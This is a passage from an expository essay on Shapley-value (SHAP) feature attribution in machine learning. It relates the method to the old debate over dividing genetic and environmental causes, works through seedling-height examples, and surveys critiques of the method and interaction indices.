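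The table also separates the choice to split interactions equally from the choice of background, which the final numbers combine. Only the comparison with a bare plot requires dividing an interaction, because the other plots differ from the seedling in at most one treatment. That comparison adds half of 18 cm to each treatment's share, weighted by how common bare plots are. The equal split therefore supplies 2.25 cm of fertiliser's 7.75 cm in the first field but only 0.45 cm of its 9.55 cm in the second, and the rest depends on the background.

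These numbers can also be calculated from the analysis of variance. In the first field, Fisher's method assigned the same seedling a deviation of 5.5 cm for fertiliser, 9.5 for water and 4.5 for their interaction. Adding half of the interaction to each of the other two gives 7.75 and 11.75. The same calculation for the second field gives 9.1 + 0.45 = 9.55 and 1.9 + 0.45 = 2.35. When features are independent, interventional SHAP therefore divides an individual's deviation from the mean as Fisher did, but splits each interaction equally among the features involved.

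Lewontin's complaint that this division explains a deviation from the average, not the height itself, also applies to Shapley attribution. The attribution divides only 19.5 of the seedling's 40 cm in the first field and 11.9 cm in the second, the amounts by which it exceeds each average. In both fields, the shares depend on the population.

Sober's example of Jane shows that this would happen even without interaction. If we treat the table of her possible heights as a program, interventional SHAP attributes +10 cm to her environment in the first population and −10 cm to her genes in the second, as the analysis of variance did.

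Machine-learning researchers had a similar dispute. Sundararajan and Najmi considered a model that adds two features, each either 1 or 2. Suppose 90% of cases have a 2 for the first feature and 50% have a 2 for the second. For a case with two 2s, the interventional shares are 0.1 and 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi objected that the shares should be equal, because the model treats the features identically and the case has the same value for both. Janzing and colleagues answered that the result makes sense, because a value further from its feature's mean does more to explain why the output is above the mean output. They are right if the question is why this case is unusual, but a person who asks how the model arrived at 4 will find it strange that one 2 counts five times as much as the other.

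### Stating the contrast

Merrick and Taly proposed that the analyst choose the background as part of the question, instead of leaving it to the software. They cited psychological research which holds that people explain a surprising event by contrasting it with a normal one. If a grading program gives an essay a B+, for instance, the student probably wants to know what separates it from essays that got an A−, not from all the other essays.

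One of their examples was a model of loan defaults that gave a high-income borrower a risk of 0.28, high enough for rejection. When the borrower was compared with all applications, 0.10 of the difference in risk was attributed to the number of recently opened accounts, and approximately nothing to credit score, income or debt-to-income ratio. When the comparison was only with accepted applications, recently opened accounts contributed 0.11, and the other three features contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 respectively. A rejected borrower is more likely to want the second comparison, since most of the applications in the first were also rejected.

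An unsuitable background can make an attribution almost useless. Merrick and Taly examined why another model gave a well-educated person a low chance of earning over $50,000. When they treated all combinations of feature values as equally likely, the method attributed nearly the whole difference to capital gains (−0.79). This person had no capital gains, like more than 90% of the people in the data. Values drawn uniformly from the full range are almost never zero, so the method was comparing the person with a hypothetical population in which most people had large capital gains.

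Merrick and Taly also warned against reporting only the average over a background. In one prediction from a model of bicycle hire, the hour of the day had a tiny average share because its positive and negative values cancelled out, even though it had the largest share of any feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons. They recommended checking how much the shares vary and grouping the reference cases that give similar results. For the seedling, this would mean reporting that fertiliser's share is 0, 11 or 20 cm, depending on the plot used for comparison.

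Their proposal resembles Northcott's answer to Sober, although they arrived at it through psychology. Naming the alternative doesn't remove the interaction, however. When the alternative is a bare plot, the 11 cm credited to fertiliser still includes 9 cm from splitting the interaction equally.

### What full access to the model changes

Lewontin thought nobody could measure a norm of reaction for a complex human trait, but anyone who can run a model can measure the equivalent for that model. Watson gives the example of a program that unexpectedly diagnoses a patient with a rare disease. The patient's doctor could run the program again with a lower heart rate and everything else unchanged. If the diagnosis disappears, the heart rate was causally responsible for it, in the sense that changing the heart rate would have changed the output.

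Sober had to assume that there was a fact about how tall Jane would have been with other genes. A program requires no such assumption, because anyone with access can run it on another input and see the number it returns. A deterministic program has no error term, and an analyst can vary its input features separately even if they are correlated in the world.

This weakens the case for population-bound summaries. Human geneticists report shares of variance partly because they can't observe the responses themselves, but someone who can query a model can. For the 40 cm seedling, three more queries give 12 cm without water, 20 cm without fertiliser and 10 cm without either, and those numbers hold in every field. They are also what a user needs for a decision. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that some applied papers wrongly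 assume that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its share. Fertiliser's share in the half-watered field is 7.75 cm, but removing the fertiliser would lower the prediction by 20 cm.

A model with twenty yes-or-no features has over a million possible inputs, too many for anyone to read in a table. An analyst can look up any point on the model's norm of reaction but still needs a summary of the whole norm.

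We know exactly how the seedling program's output depends on its inputs, but fertiliser's share of the 30 cm gain can still be anything from 2 to 20 cm. Complete knowledge of the function therefore doesn't determine the shares. This strengthens Lewontin's claim about single cases, since his critics could suspect that genes and environment seem to have no definite shares only because we know too little about development.

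Knowing the program is not the same as knowing the plant. Suppose someone trains a model on a field that contains only bare and fully treated plots. All three of these formulas fit the data perfectly:

$$10 + 30f \qquad\qquad 10 + 30w \qquad\qquad 10 + 30fw$$

Relative to a bare plot, the Shapley values for fertiliser and water are 30 and 0 under the first formula, 0 and 30 under the second, and 15 and 15 under the third. Each attribution is correct for its own formula, but the field provides no evidence about which formula is correct for the plants. Watson calls this problem "ambiguous fidelity". People agree that an explanation should be faithful, but disagree about whether it should be faithful to the model or to the process that generated the data.

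His example is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low risk. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and sent those patients straight to intensive care, where the extra attention lowered their death rate. An attribution showing that asthma reduced the predicted risk would describe the model accurately, but a hospital that concluded asthma itself lowers the risk could send these patients home.

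### Does a model supply a common currency?

Sober thought that causes need a common unit before anyone can ask how much each contributed. An additive model has one by design, because it computes a number for each feature, all in the same unit, and sums them. These numbers correspond to Sober's imaginary height particles. Although Jane's actual growth has no separate genetic and environmental parts to count, a program can compute her height by adding a number for her genotype to a number for her environment.

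Bordt and von Luxburg proved that interventional SHAP recovers each feature's own term in any additive model, even if the features strongly depend on each other. The terms need a zero point, because one could add 5 to fertiliser's term and subtract 5 from water's without changing any prediction. SHAP sets each term's average over the background data to zero. They also show that when features interact, Shapley values include the interactions in the scores for single features, so a feature's score also depends on the values of the others.

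When a model multiplies its features, they don't contribute separate amounts to the prediction. Sarpong and Commey use the model $f = x_1 x_2$ with both inputs equal to 1. If the baseline is 0 for both features, each gets a share of 1/2. If the baseline is 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, the shares are 0 and 1. They describe both answers as valid relative to their baselines. But the first answer divides something that neither feature produces alone, like the height of Northcott's corn plant, while the second is just the effect of changing one feature.

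Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, as in Naive Bayes, but it also changes the quantity being explained. Many classifiers add up evidence on the scale of *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't, then convert the total into a probability. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the most important feature, and even the sign of a feature's share, could depend on whether they explained the log-odds, the probability or the final decision.

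Even with a single feature, the sign of the attribution can depend on whether the model's output is expressed as a probability or in log-odds. Suppose a model gives a third of borrowers a 1% chance of repaying and the rest a 90% chance, so the average is about 60%. A borrower with a 55% chance is below average. In log-odds, the two groups are at −4.60 and 2.20, which average −0.07, and the borrower is at 0.20, which is above average. The feature's attribution is therefore negative in probability and positive in log-odds. An additive scale inside the model puts the features' contributions in the same units, but those units don't convert into percentage points at a fixed rate.

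Some programs have definite contributions that SHAP can't detect. Suppose two programs each calculate height by adding 10 cm to the results of a fertiliser routine and a water routine. When both treatments are present, the routines return 5 and 25 in the first program, and 20 and 10 in the second. If each routine also returns the right number when its treatment is alone, the two programs give the same height for all four combinations of treatments. Anyone who reads the code can see how much each routine contributed, as with the bricks in Ann and Bob's wall, and that these amounts differ between the programs. The Shapley values are 11 and 19 for both programs because they depend only on the outputs.

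Many researchers consider this a virtue. Janzing and colleagues list it as a standard requirement, called *implementation invariance*, under which two models that compute the same function must receive the same attributions. This requirement is sensible if the user cares only about what the model does. But Sober's notion of contribution concerned the process that produced an effect, so a method that meets the requirement can measure only differences. Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT do follow a network's internal steps, but they too need a rule for dividing credit where those steps combine signals nonlinearly.

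### What the 2026 checklist asks for

By 2026 there were dozens of ways to compute attributions, and Shapley values were only one family. Sarpong and Commey classify the methods by choices such as the value function, the reference used for comparison, and the rule for passing credit through a network. They argue that every method makes assumptions, and that someone who reports "the Shapley value" of a feature without naming the value function has not specified a number. For models of tabular data, such as credit records, they recommend the interventional version by default. For images, they advise against the once common all-black baseline and suggest a blurred copy of the image instead.

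They also propose a checklist of ten items for authors to report. Five of them determine what the attribution means, and the seedling example needs only a line for each:

| Item | The 40 cm seedling |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The four-cell table; height in centimetres |
| Features | Fertiliser and water, each given or not |
| Baseline or background | Half the plots watered and, independently, half fertilised |
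| Value function | Interventional |
| Path or sampling of orders | Both orders, computed exactly |

The other items concern the evidence for the result. Authors should state which axioms the method satisfies, how large the approximation error is, and which known failures might apply. They should also report a measure of how faithful or stable the attribution is, and a sanity check, such as replacing the model's learned weights with random ones to see whether the attribution changes. One worked example is a credit-risk model with 14 features and a background of 1,000 records. Its report includes a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated at 0.71, so the shares may understate their joint effect.

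On this view, dependence on a baseline is a fault only if authors leave it undisclosed or claim that their attribution is the only correct one. That standard is reasonable and would have prevented much of the confusion over Jane. Sarpong and Commey offer the checklist as a proposal, not as a standard the field has adopted.

None of the ten items requires an author to report the size of the interactions. An author could complete the list for the seedling and report 7.75 and 11.75 cm without telling readers that fertiliser adds 2 cm to a dry plant and 20 cm to a watered one. With two features, printing the model's four outputs would be enough to show this.

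## What an averaged attribution leaves out, 2020 to 2026

Shapley attribution gives every feature a definite share of a prediction, even when the features interact. Lewontin denied that a single result of interacting causes can be divided this way. Averaging each feature's contribution over the orders in which features can be added might answer his objection, or it might only hide how much the contribution varies with the order. We can find out by checking how much of the original table can be recovered from the averages.

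### Different plants with the same shares

SHAP's additive explanation of the seedling program gave heights of 10, 21, 29 and 40 cm. Suppose a second variety of seedling really grows to these heights, and that in a third variety either treatment alone does most of the work of both:

| | Neither | Fertiliser only | Water only | Both | Loss without fertiliser | Loss without water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
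| Original variety | 10 cm | 12 cm | 20 cm | 40 cm | 20 cm | 28 cm |
| Second variety | 10 cm | 21 cm | 29 cm | 40 cm | 11 cm | 19 cm |
| Third variety | 10 cm | 30 cm | 38 cm | 40 cm | 2 cm | 10 cm |

The interaction is 18 cm in the original variety, zero in the second and −18 cm in the third. Yet with the bare plot as the baseline, the Shapley values are 11 cm for fertiliser and 19 cm for water in all three. Depending on the variety, a seedling that gets only water will be 20, 11 or 2 cm shorter than one that gets both treatments, and someone who knows only the Shapley values can't tell which.

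With $n$ features, a value function assigns a separate value to each of the $2^n - 1$ non-empty groups of features, while an attribution has only $n$ shares. Two features have three values and two shares, and twenty features have 1,048,575 values and 20 shares. Infinitely many value functions therefore have the same attribution. This is true of any rule that reports one number per feature, including Shapley's.

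If the features don't interact, the value of any group is the sum of its members' shares, so the shares leave nothing out. An attribution is complete only in these cases, where the effect was already easy to divide. A reader can't tell from the shares alone whether a model's features interact.

### Models that multiply

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, gave an example in which the shares contain almost no information about individual features. A model multiplies independent inputs that each have an average of zero. If any input is unknown, the expected output is zero, so only the full set of features has any value. The whole output is then a single dividend, split equally among the features whatever their values.

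For example, inputs of 100, 1 and 0.1 have a product of 10, and each gets a share of 3.33. Adding 1 to the first input raises the product by 0.1, but adding 1 to the last raises it by 100. Equal shares make some sense here, because doubling any of the inputs doubles the product. But the shares would be the same for any other three numbers with a product of 10.

Kumar and colleagues blamed the additivity axiom, the part of linearity that concerns sums of games. They quoted a game theory textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein that calls this axiom "not nearly so innocent as the other two", meaning symmetry and the null-player condition. Without additivity, one could divide the total equally between the features that make any difference. Fertiliser and water would each get 15 cm in every variety, which is wrong for the second variety, where their effects are 11 and 19 cm and don't interact.

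The additivity axiom rules out equal division and makes the shares match the separate effects in additive models, which is a good reason to accept it for those models. But Kumar and colleagues argued that when a model multiplies its inputs, Shapley values are as uninformative for predicting the effect of changing an input as equal division is when a model adds them.

### Measuring what the shares lose

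Interactions can also make a feature's share disappear. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, in *Shapley Residuals* (2021), imagined a university that scores applicants only by gender and department, and admits those with a score above zero:

| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 2 (admitted) | −4 (rejected) |
| Women | 0 (rejected) | 2 (admitted) |

Suppose all four kinds of applicant are equally common, so the average score is 0. For a woman applying to department A, learning her gender first raises the expected score from 0 to 1. Learning it after her department lowers the expected score from 1 to 0. Her gender therefore has a Shapley value of zero, and by the same calculation so does her department, even though department A rejected her and would have admitted a man.

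Kumar and colleagues proposed reporting a *Shapley residual* alongside each share to measure how much the feature's effects depend on other features. They based it on a method from *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (2017), which places each group of players at a corner of a cube, or of a square if there are two players. Each edge of the square represents adding one treatment.

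For the original seedlings, fertiliser adds 2 cm along the edge without water and 20 cm along the opposite edge, where the plot is already watered. Along the other two edges the gardener adds water, so fertiliser contributes zero. If fertiliser had a definite contribution at each corner, both routes from the bare plot to the full treatment would give the same total. But adding fertiliser first gives 2 + 0 = 2 cm, and adding water first gives 0 + 20 = 20 cm, so no set of contributions fits all four edges.

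The method finds the closest fit by least squares. It assigns fertiliser 0 cm at the bare plot, 6.5 cm with fertiliser only, −4.5 cm with water only and 11 cm with both, which is fertiliser's Shapley value. The fit differs from the actual change along each edge by 4.5 cm, which is also the size of the interaction term in Fisher's analysis of a balanced field. These four errors are the residual, and the square root of the sum of their squares gives its overall size, 9 cm.

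In the second variety, both routes give 11 cm and the residual is zero, which distinguishes this variety from the original. In the third variety, the treatments partly replace each other and the residual is again 9 cm in size, so only the signs of the errors distinguish this variety from the original. An analyst who reported only the size would warn the gardener that the 11 cm is unreliable, but would not say whether the loss would be larger or smaller.

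Residuals can also help identify which features interact. Kumar and colleagues compared the models $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ and $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, with independent inputs that average zero. When every input is 1, all the Shapley values are 1 in both models. But in the second model, the residuals are non-zero for $x_2$ and $x_3$ individually, and zero for $x_1$ and for $x_2$ and $x_3$ as a pair. This shows that $x_2$ and $x_3$ interact only with each other. Increasing $x_2$ by 1 raises this model's output by 2, twice as much as increasing $x_1$ by 1.

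With the conditional value function, a residual can come from correlated data as well as from an interaction in the model. Kumar and colleagues considered the additive model $x_1 + 3x_2$, with both inputs equal to 1 and a correlation of $\alpha$. The conditional shares are $1 + \alpha$ and $3 - \alpha$, and the residuals grow in proportion to $\alpha$. When the correlation is close to 1, both shares are near 2, even though $x_2$ has three times the effect of $x_1$.

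### Predicting the effect of a change

Many people use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) cite researchers who studied clinical trials and interpreted Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival result. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such inferences can be unreliable even when a model has only one feature and therefore no interactions.

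Suppose a program predicts plant height from water alone, and its baseline is a dry plot, where it predicts 10 cm. In one version of the program, height rises steadily to 40 cm at a full dose of water. In a second version, it rises to 50 cm at two thirds of a dose, then falls to 40 cm at a full dose as the roots begin to drown. Water's share at a full dose is 30 cm in both versions, because the shares must sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Slightly more water would increase the predicted height in the first version and reduce it in the second.

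Bilodeau and colleagues generalised this to any method with two properties. *Completeness* is the efficiency axiom, with the model's average output as the starting point. *Linearity*, in their sense, means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's share depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

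Their theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and some of the background data must lie outside the range of changes the user cares about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models don't.

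Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the input and any share, some model has both. A user who sees only the share therefore can't rule out either of two hypotheses, such as "more water would help" and "more water would harm". In the notation of statistical tests, the result is

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Here specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of accepting the second when it is true. Each is the lowest value across all possible models. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always accepting the second hypothesis gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues call any such strategy random guessing, because it ignores the model, and they proved that no use of the attribution can guarantee a better combination of specificity and sensitivity.

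A SHAP user with a well-behaved model might be right every time, so the theorem doesn't mean that half of all conclusions from SHAP are wrong. But the user would need evidence other than the attribution to know that the model was well behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated an average error for models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. For an input of 1 and certain backgrounds, the sign of the share gives the wrong direction of change in 25% to 50% of these models.

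They then tested real neural networks, training ten on each of five tabular and three image datasets and sampling 20 inputs per dataset. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and recorded whether increasing or decreasing it gave the higher average output and whether its effect on the output was unusually large. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted both results little better than chance in almost all the experiments. Methods that examine the model close to the input, such as measuring its slope there, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

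These experiments test a common use of SHAP, not its definition. A positive share means that a feature's actual value raises the prediction compared with the background, but it doesn't imply that a larger value would raise it further. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a person's only feature has a positive share but is already at the best possible value, so changing it in either direction would lower the person's score.

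The sign of a Shapley value can be misleading even for a model without interactions. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses the model $x_1 - x_2^2$ and a person with $x_1 = 16$ and $x_2 = 4$. If the background values of $x_2$ are spread evenly from 2 to 5, the Shapley value of $x_2$ is −3. If they are spread evenly from 2 to 8, it is +12. In both cases, reducing $x_2$ would raise the person's score, because near $x_2 = 4$ the output falls by about 8 for each unit that $x_2$ increases.

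Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then running the model on the changed inputs. Assuming a limit on how fast the output can change, they calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model responds to 5% changes in any of ten features, with no false alarms and over 90% sensitivity. This takes many runs to answer one question, but unlike an attribution, it measures the effect the user wants to know.

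### High scores for features that don't matter

João Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang objected that SHAP can rank features in the wrong order when explaining a prediction. They call a feature *relevant* if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and *irrelevant* otherwise. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree with four features in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value.

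*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a simpler example with only two features. Converted to seedlings, the example is a variety that grows to 40 cm with extra water, whether or not it is fertilised. Without extra water, it grows to 10 cm if unfertilised and 50 cm if fertilised. For a seedling given both treatments, water alone guarantees the prediction of 40 cm, so water is relevant and fertiliser is irrelevant.

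If all four treatments are equally common, the average height is 35 cm. It is 40 cm for watered plots and 45 cm for fertilised ones. The Shapley values are

$$\text{Water: } \tfrac12\bigl[(40-35)+(40-45)\bigr] = 0 \qquad \text{Fertiliser: } \tfrac12\bigl[(45-35)+(40-40)\bigr] = 5$$

In one of Létoffé and colleagues' examples, the feature that determines the prediction gets no credit and the irrelevant one gets all of it. In another, which has three features, the only relevant one scores 0, while the irrelevant ones score 0.083 and −0.5.

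Water's score of exactly zero is a coincidence. Water gets +10 cm in comparison with a bare plot and −10 cm in comparison with a plot that has only fertiliser, and these cancel. If the dry, fertilised seedling had grown to 49 cm instead of 50, water would have scored 0.375 cm. Fertiliser's positive score is not a coincidence. The method averages over cases in which the water is missing, so fertiliser would get a non-zero score whenever it made any difference to dry seedlings.

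Such cases also arise outside small tables where the output jumps from one value to another. Létoffé and colleagues construct models with continuous inputs and outputs, including some whose output can change only at a limited rate, in which the decisive feature still scores 0 and the other one 0.5.

These examples refute the claim that a higher SHAP score always means a feature did more to determine the prediction. They don't prove that the scores fail to measure what SHAP defines them to measure. If we know nothing about a seedling, learning that it got fertiliser raises its expected height from 35 to 45 cm. If we already know that it was watered, learning about the fertiliser adds nothing useful. The SHAP score averages these two situations, while Marques-Silva and Huang's definition of relevance depends on which features guarantee the prediction.

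### Is the value function to blame?

Létoffé and colleagues would keep Shapley values but replace the value function, which they blame for the problem. The existing function uses the expected output. Theirs gives a group of features the value 1 if those features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. In the variety with the 40 cm prediction, water then gets a score of 1 and fertiliser a score of 0. In general, a feature gets a score of 0 if and only if it is irrelevant. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) had also proposed changing the value function, along with a simple modification to the SHAP software.

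Under the replacement, each treatment scores one half in both the original variety and the additive second variety, because only the two treatments together guarantee a height of 40 cm. The new scores still don't distinguish the two tables, and they no longer show that water has a larger effect than fertiliser.

For models that predict numbers, Létoffé and colleagues allow a tolerance, so that a small change in the output counts as no change. If the gardener ignores differences of up to 15 cm, the original variety still gives one half to each treatment. In the second variety, water alone guarantees at least 29 cm, which now counts as the same as 40 cm, so water scores 1 and fertiliser scores 0. Removing the fertiliser would still reduce the height by 11 cm. The analyst has to choose the tolerance before the calculation, and that choice can determine the whole result.

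Létoffé and colleagues compared their software, nuSHAP, with SHAP on eleven datasets, using 50 test cases for each tabular dataset and 20 for images of handwritten digits. They scored the agreement between the two programs' top five features from 0 to 1, giving more weight to the highest ranks. The average agreement was 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers and 0.70 for a small logic problem, but below 0.45 for most of the others and zero for the digits. They concluded that there was "essentially no correlation". This is too strong for the small datasets, although some agreement is likely by chance when there are few features to rank.

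The disagreement also doesn't show which ranking is better, because the programs measure different things. Checking a guarantee for every possible input is often impractical, so nuSHAP can check it only for a sample, such as the training data. If no two cases in the sample share a value for any feature, any single measurement identifies the case and so "guarantees" its prediction. All the features then get equal scores, as they did in Sundararajan and Najmi's experiment with diabetes patients.

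Others have tried to keep some of Shapley's properties without using the usual score. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on explaining database query results, suggests other measures derived from the Shapley value as candidates for machine learning. By July 2026, lists of the method's limitations routinely included misleading importance scores. One such list appears in the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), which also notes that much research on feature attribution is still based on Shapley values.

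### An average is what it claims to be

A defender of SHAP can reply that these objections dispute a claim that isn't part of the method. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* defines a feature's value as its average contribution to groups of features. The examples are consistent with this definition, since fertiliser's average effect over the two orders is 11 cm in all three varieties.

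This is a good defence of the numbers as answers to the question in the definition, but people usually want one of three other things. If they want fertiliser's share of one seedling's height, the 11 cm depends on splitting the interaction "completely uniformly", in the words of *InstaSHAP* (2025). That split adds 9 cm to fertiliser's effect on a bare plot in the original variety and subtracts 9 cm from it in the third variety. If they want to predict what happens without fertiliser, 11 cm is correct only for the second variety. If they want fertiliser's share of the variation in a field, the 11 cm doesn't measure it.

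People often describe the method as doing more than its definition guarantees. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) says that Shapley values attribute relevance to features "according to how the model relies on them". But a program that relies on fertiliser mainly when there is water, as one for the original variety does, has the same Shapley values as a program for the third variety, which relies on fertiliser mainly when there is no water.

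### Fairness between features

Another defence is that a Shapley value is meant to divide something fairly, not to measure causes. This works well when people have to share a total, as the consultants Clara and David did. An agreement between them settles the request for shares of a single result, but it does so by decision rather than by discovering a fact. It doesn't settle the other two requests, because people can't decide how much the heights in a field vary or what a dry plant would do.

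Feature attribution rarely involves distributing anything. The axioms also require equal treatment of features, not of the people the model judges. The university's attribution satisfies every axiom, yet it assigns zero to gender for a woman whom department A would have admitted if she were a man. An auditor looking for discrimination should compare applicants who differ only in gender, which would expose the problem.

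A dishonest developer can make such problems harder to find. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated when given realistic applicants but behaved fairly on the unrealistic combinations of features that SHAP often generates, so the explanations made the models look fair. The Shapley axioms don't prevent this, because they don't require the value function to use only cases that could occur.

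### What a summary may omit

SHAP's defenders can argue that a list of twenty shares is useful even though it leaves things out, as all summaries do. A farmer can use average rainfall to choose a crop, for example, even though it can't show whether it will rain on Tuesday.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives this defence some mathematical support. It calls an explanation informative if learning it reduces the complexity of the set of models the user still considers possible. SHAP is always informative in this sense for decision trees of limited depth, given enough data points. This is compatible with Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which concerns a richer class of models and a particular question about each feature.

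The proof gives less reason for optimism about the individual shares, because it relies on their total. Anyone who knows the prediction can use that total to work out the model's average output. This rules out trees with a different average, but it doesn't help the gardener decide whether to keep buying fertiliser.

An averaged attribution can reasonably leave out individual plants when the aim is to describe variation across a field. It isn't enough for intervening on one plant, because the interaction it omits accounts for the difference between losing 20 cm and losing 2 cm. Reporting residuals would make SHAP a better summary for this purpose, just as a standard deviation makes an average more useful, but a model with twenty features has over ten million edges on which to calculate them.

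Users also defend SHAP by pointing to its results. Létoffé and colleagues quote researchers who acknowledge its limitations but cite "its demonstrated effectiveness", its role in scientific discoveries and the more than 34,000 citations that Lundberg and Lee's paper had received by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity can't establish rigour, and call for a reassessment of the most important conclusions based on SHAP. They are right about the citations, but discoveries are better evidence if someone has confirmed them by other means. In those cases SHAP helped researchers decide where to look, and the confirming experiment is the reason to believe the result.

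### Rankings

Many users only want to know which features matter most, not their exact shares. With two features and one baseline, Shapley values are reliable for this. In all three varieties, water leads fertiliser by 8 cm, whether one compares their shares, their effects when each is added alone or the losses when each is removed.

The ranking can be sensible with three features too. Kumar and colleagues use an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. If a beetle has both mutations, people prefer to explain its long wings by the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary. The Shapley ranking agrees with this preference, although Kumar and colleagues thought that dividing the result between the three causes was at odds with it. Compared with a beetle that has none of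 the causes, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation.

A ranking alone still doesn't answer any of the three requests. It can't give the size of a share or an effect, and with three or more features, the one with the largest share may not be the best one to intervene on. In the earlier example of a solvent, a dust and a mould, the mould had the largest average share of the disease, but removing the solvent would have prevented more cases.

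There is also little evidence that people use the rankings well. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output and trusted it too much when deciding whether a model was ready for use. Another study found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. Both studies date from 2020 or earlier, and better training or software may have helped since then, but readers can still easily miss what the bars in a SHAP chart measure because the chart looks familiar.

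Rankings can even depend on how many times the same fact appears in the data. Kumar and colleagues proved that duplicating a feature changes the conditional shares of the others. In a field where half the plots get water and, independently, half get fertiliser, the fully treated seedling has shares of 7.75 cm for fertiliser and 11.75 cm for water. Suppose the analyst adds a second water gauge as another feature, and it always gives the same reading as the first. Fertiliser's share rises to 8.5 cm, while each gauge gets 5.5 cm. Fertiliser now ranks first instead of second, although the plants and the predictions are unchanged.

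## Reporting interactions instead of dividing them, 1999 to 2026

If an interaction has no natural division between its causes, one remedy is to report it as a separate term. The fully treated seedling's 30 cm gain over a bare plot then consists of 2 cm for fertiliser, 10 cm for water and 18 cm for the combination. The Shapley value starts from the same three dividends but then splits the 18 cm between fertiliser and water.

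These numbers are enough to rebuild the whole table. The bare plot yields 10 cm, fertiliser raises this to 12, water raises it to 20, and both raise it to 10 + 2 + 10 + 18 = 40. The shares of 11 and 19 cm don't allow this, since all three of the varieties compared earlier have them. Only the dividends tell the varieties apart:

| Variety | Fertiliser | Water | Both together | Shapley values | Loss without fertiliser |
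|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 10 | 18 | 11 and 19 | 20 cm |
| Treatments simply add | 11 | 19 | 0 | 11 and 19 | 11 cm |
| Treatments partly replace each other | 20 | 28 | −18 | 11 and 19 | 2 cm |

A gardener can get the last column by adding the number for fertiliser alone to the interaction. But reporting the interaction separately leaves 18 of the original seedling's 30 cm assigned to neither treatment, which matches what Lewontin said about single cases.

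### Why the axioms no longer give one answer

A full list of dividends soon becomes too long to print, so analysts usually report only single features and pairs. They must then decide what to do with interactions among three or more features. In the earlier lamp example, combining fertiliser, water and the lamp yields 12 cm that no pair would produce.

Shapley's axioms extend easily to scores for pairs, but they don't settle where the 12 cm should go. Linearity allows us to consider it by itself. Symmetry requires equal scores for the three treatments, say $a$, and equal scores for the three pairs, say $b$. Efficiency then requires

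$$3a + 3b = 12$$

If only single treatments get scores, there is no $b$, and $a$ must be 4. Once pairs get scores too, any $a$ and $b$ that sum to 4 satisfy the conditions. To get a unique answer, researchers have had to add a condition or drop an existing one.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, compare the main proposals and add their own. Most of them build on the interaction between features $i$ and $j$ when a set $T$ of other features is already present:

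$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)$$

For fertiliser and water this is 18 cm without the lamp and 30 cm with it. A similar alternating sum defines $\Delta_S(T)$ for a larger group $S$, and $\Delta_S(\emptyset)$ is the group's dividend.

In 1999, Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens proposed averaging the interaction over the sets of other features that might be present, much as Shapley had averaged the effect of one player:

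$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|S|-|T|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\,\Delta_S(T)$$

Fertiliser and water score (18 + 30)/2 = 24 cm. A recursive condition makes this index unique: a pair's score must equal the change in one feature's score when the other goes from absent to present. Single features keep their Shapley values, which already sum to the total, so adding the scores for pairs takes the sum above the total and violates efficiency. In the original example with two treatments, the index gives 11 and 19 for the single treatments and 18 for the pair, which counts the interaction twice.

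The Shapley–Taylor index, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2020, keeps efficiency. The analyst chooses a maximum group size $k$. Smaller groups get only their dividends, and the groups of size $k$ absorb every larger interaction:

$$I(S) = \frac{k}{n} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \binom{n-1}{|T|}^{-1} \Delta_S(T) \qquad \text{for } |S| = k$$

Faith-Shap instead treats the scores as a model of the value function. It chooses scores $E_T$ for all groups up to size $k$ that minimise

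$$\sum_{S} \mu(S)\Bigl[v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \le k} E_T\Bigr]^2$$

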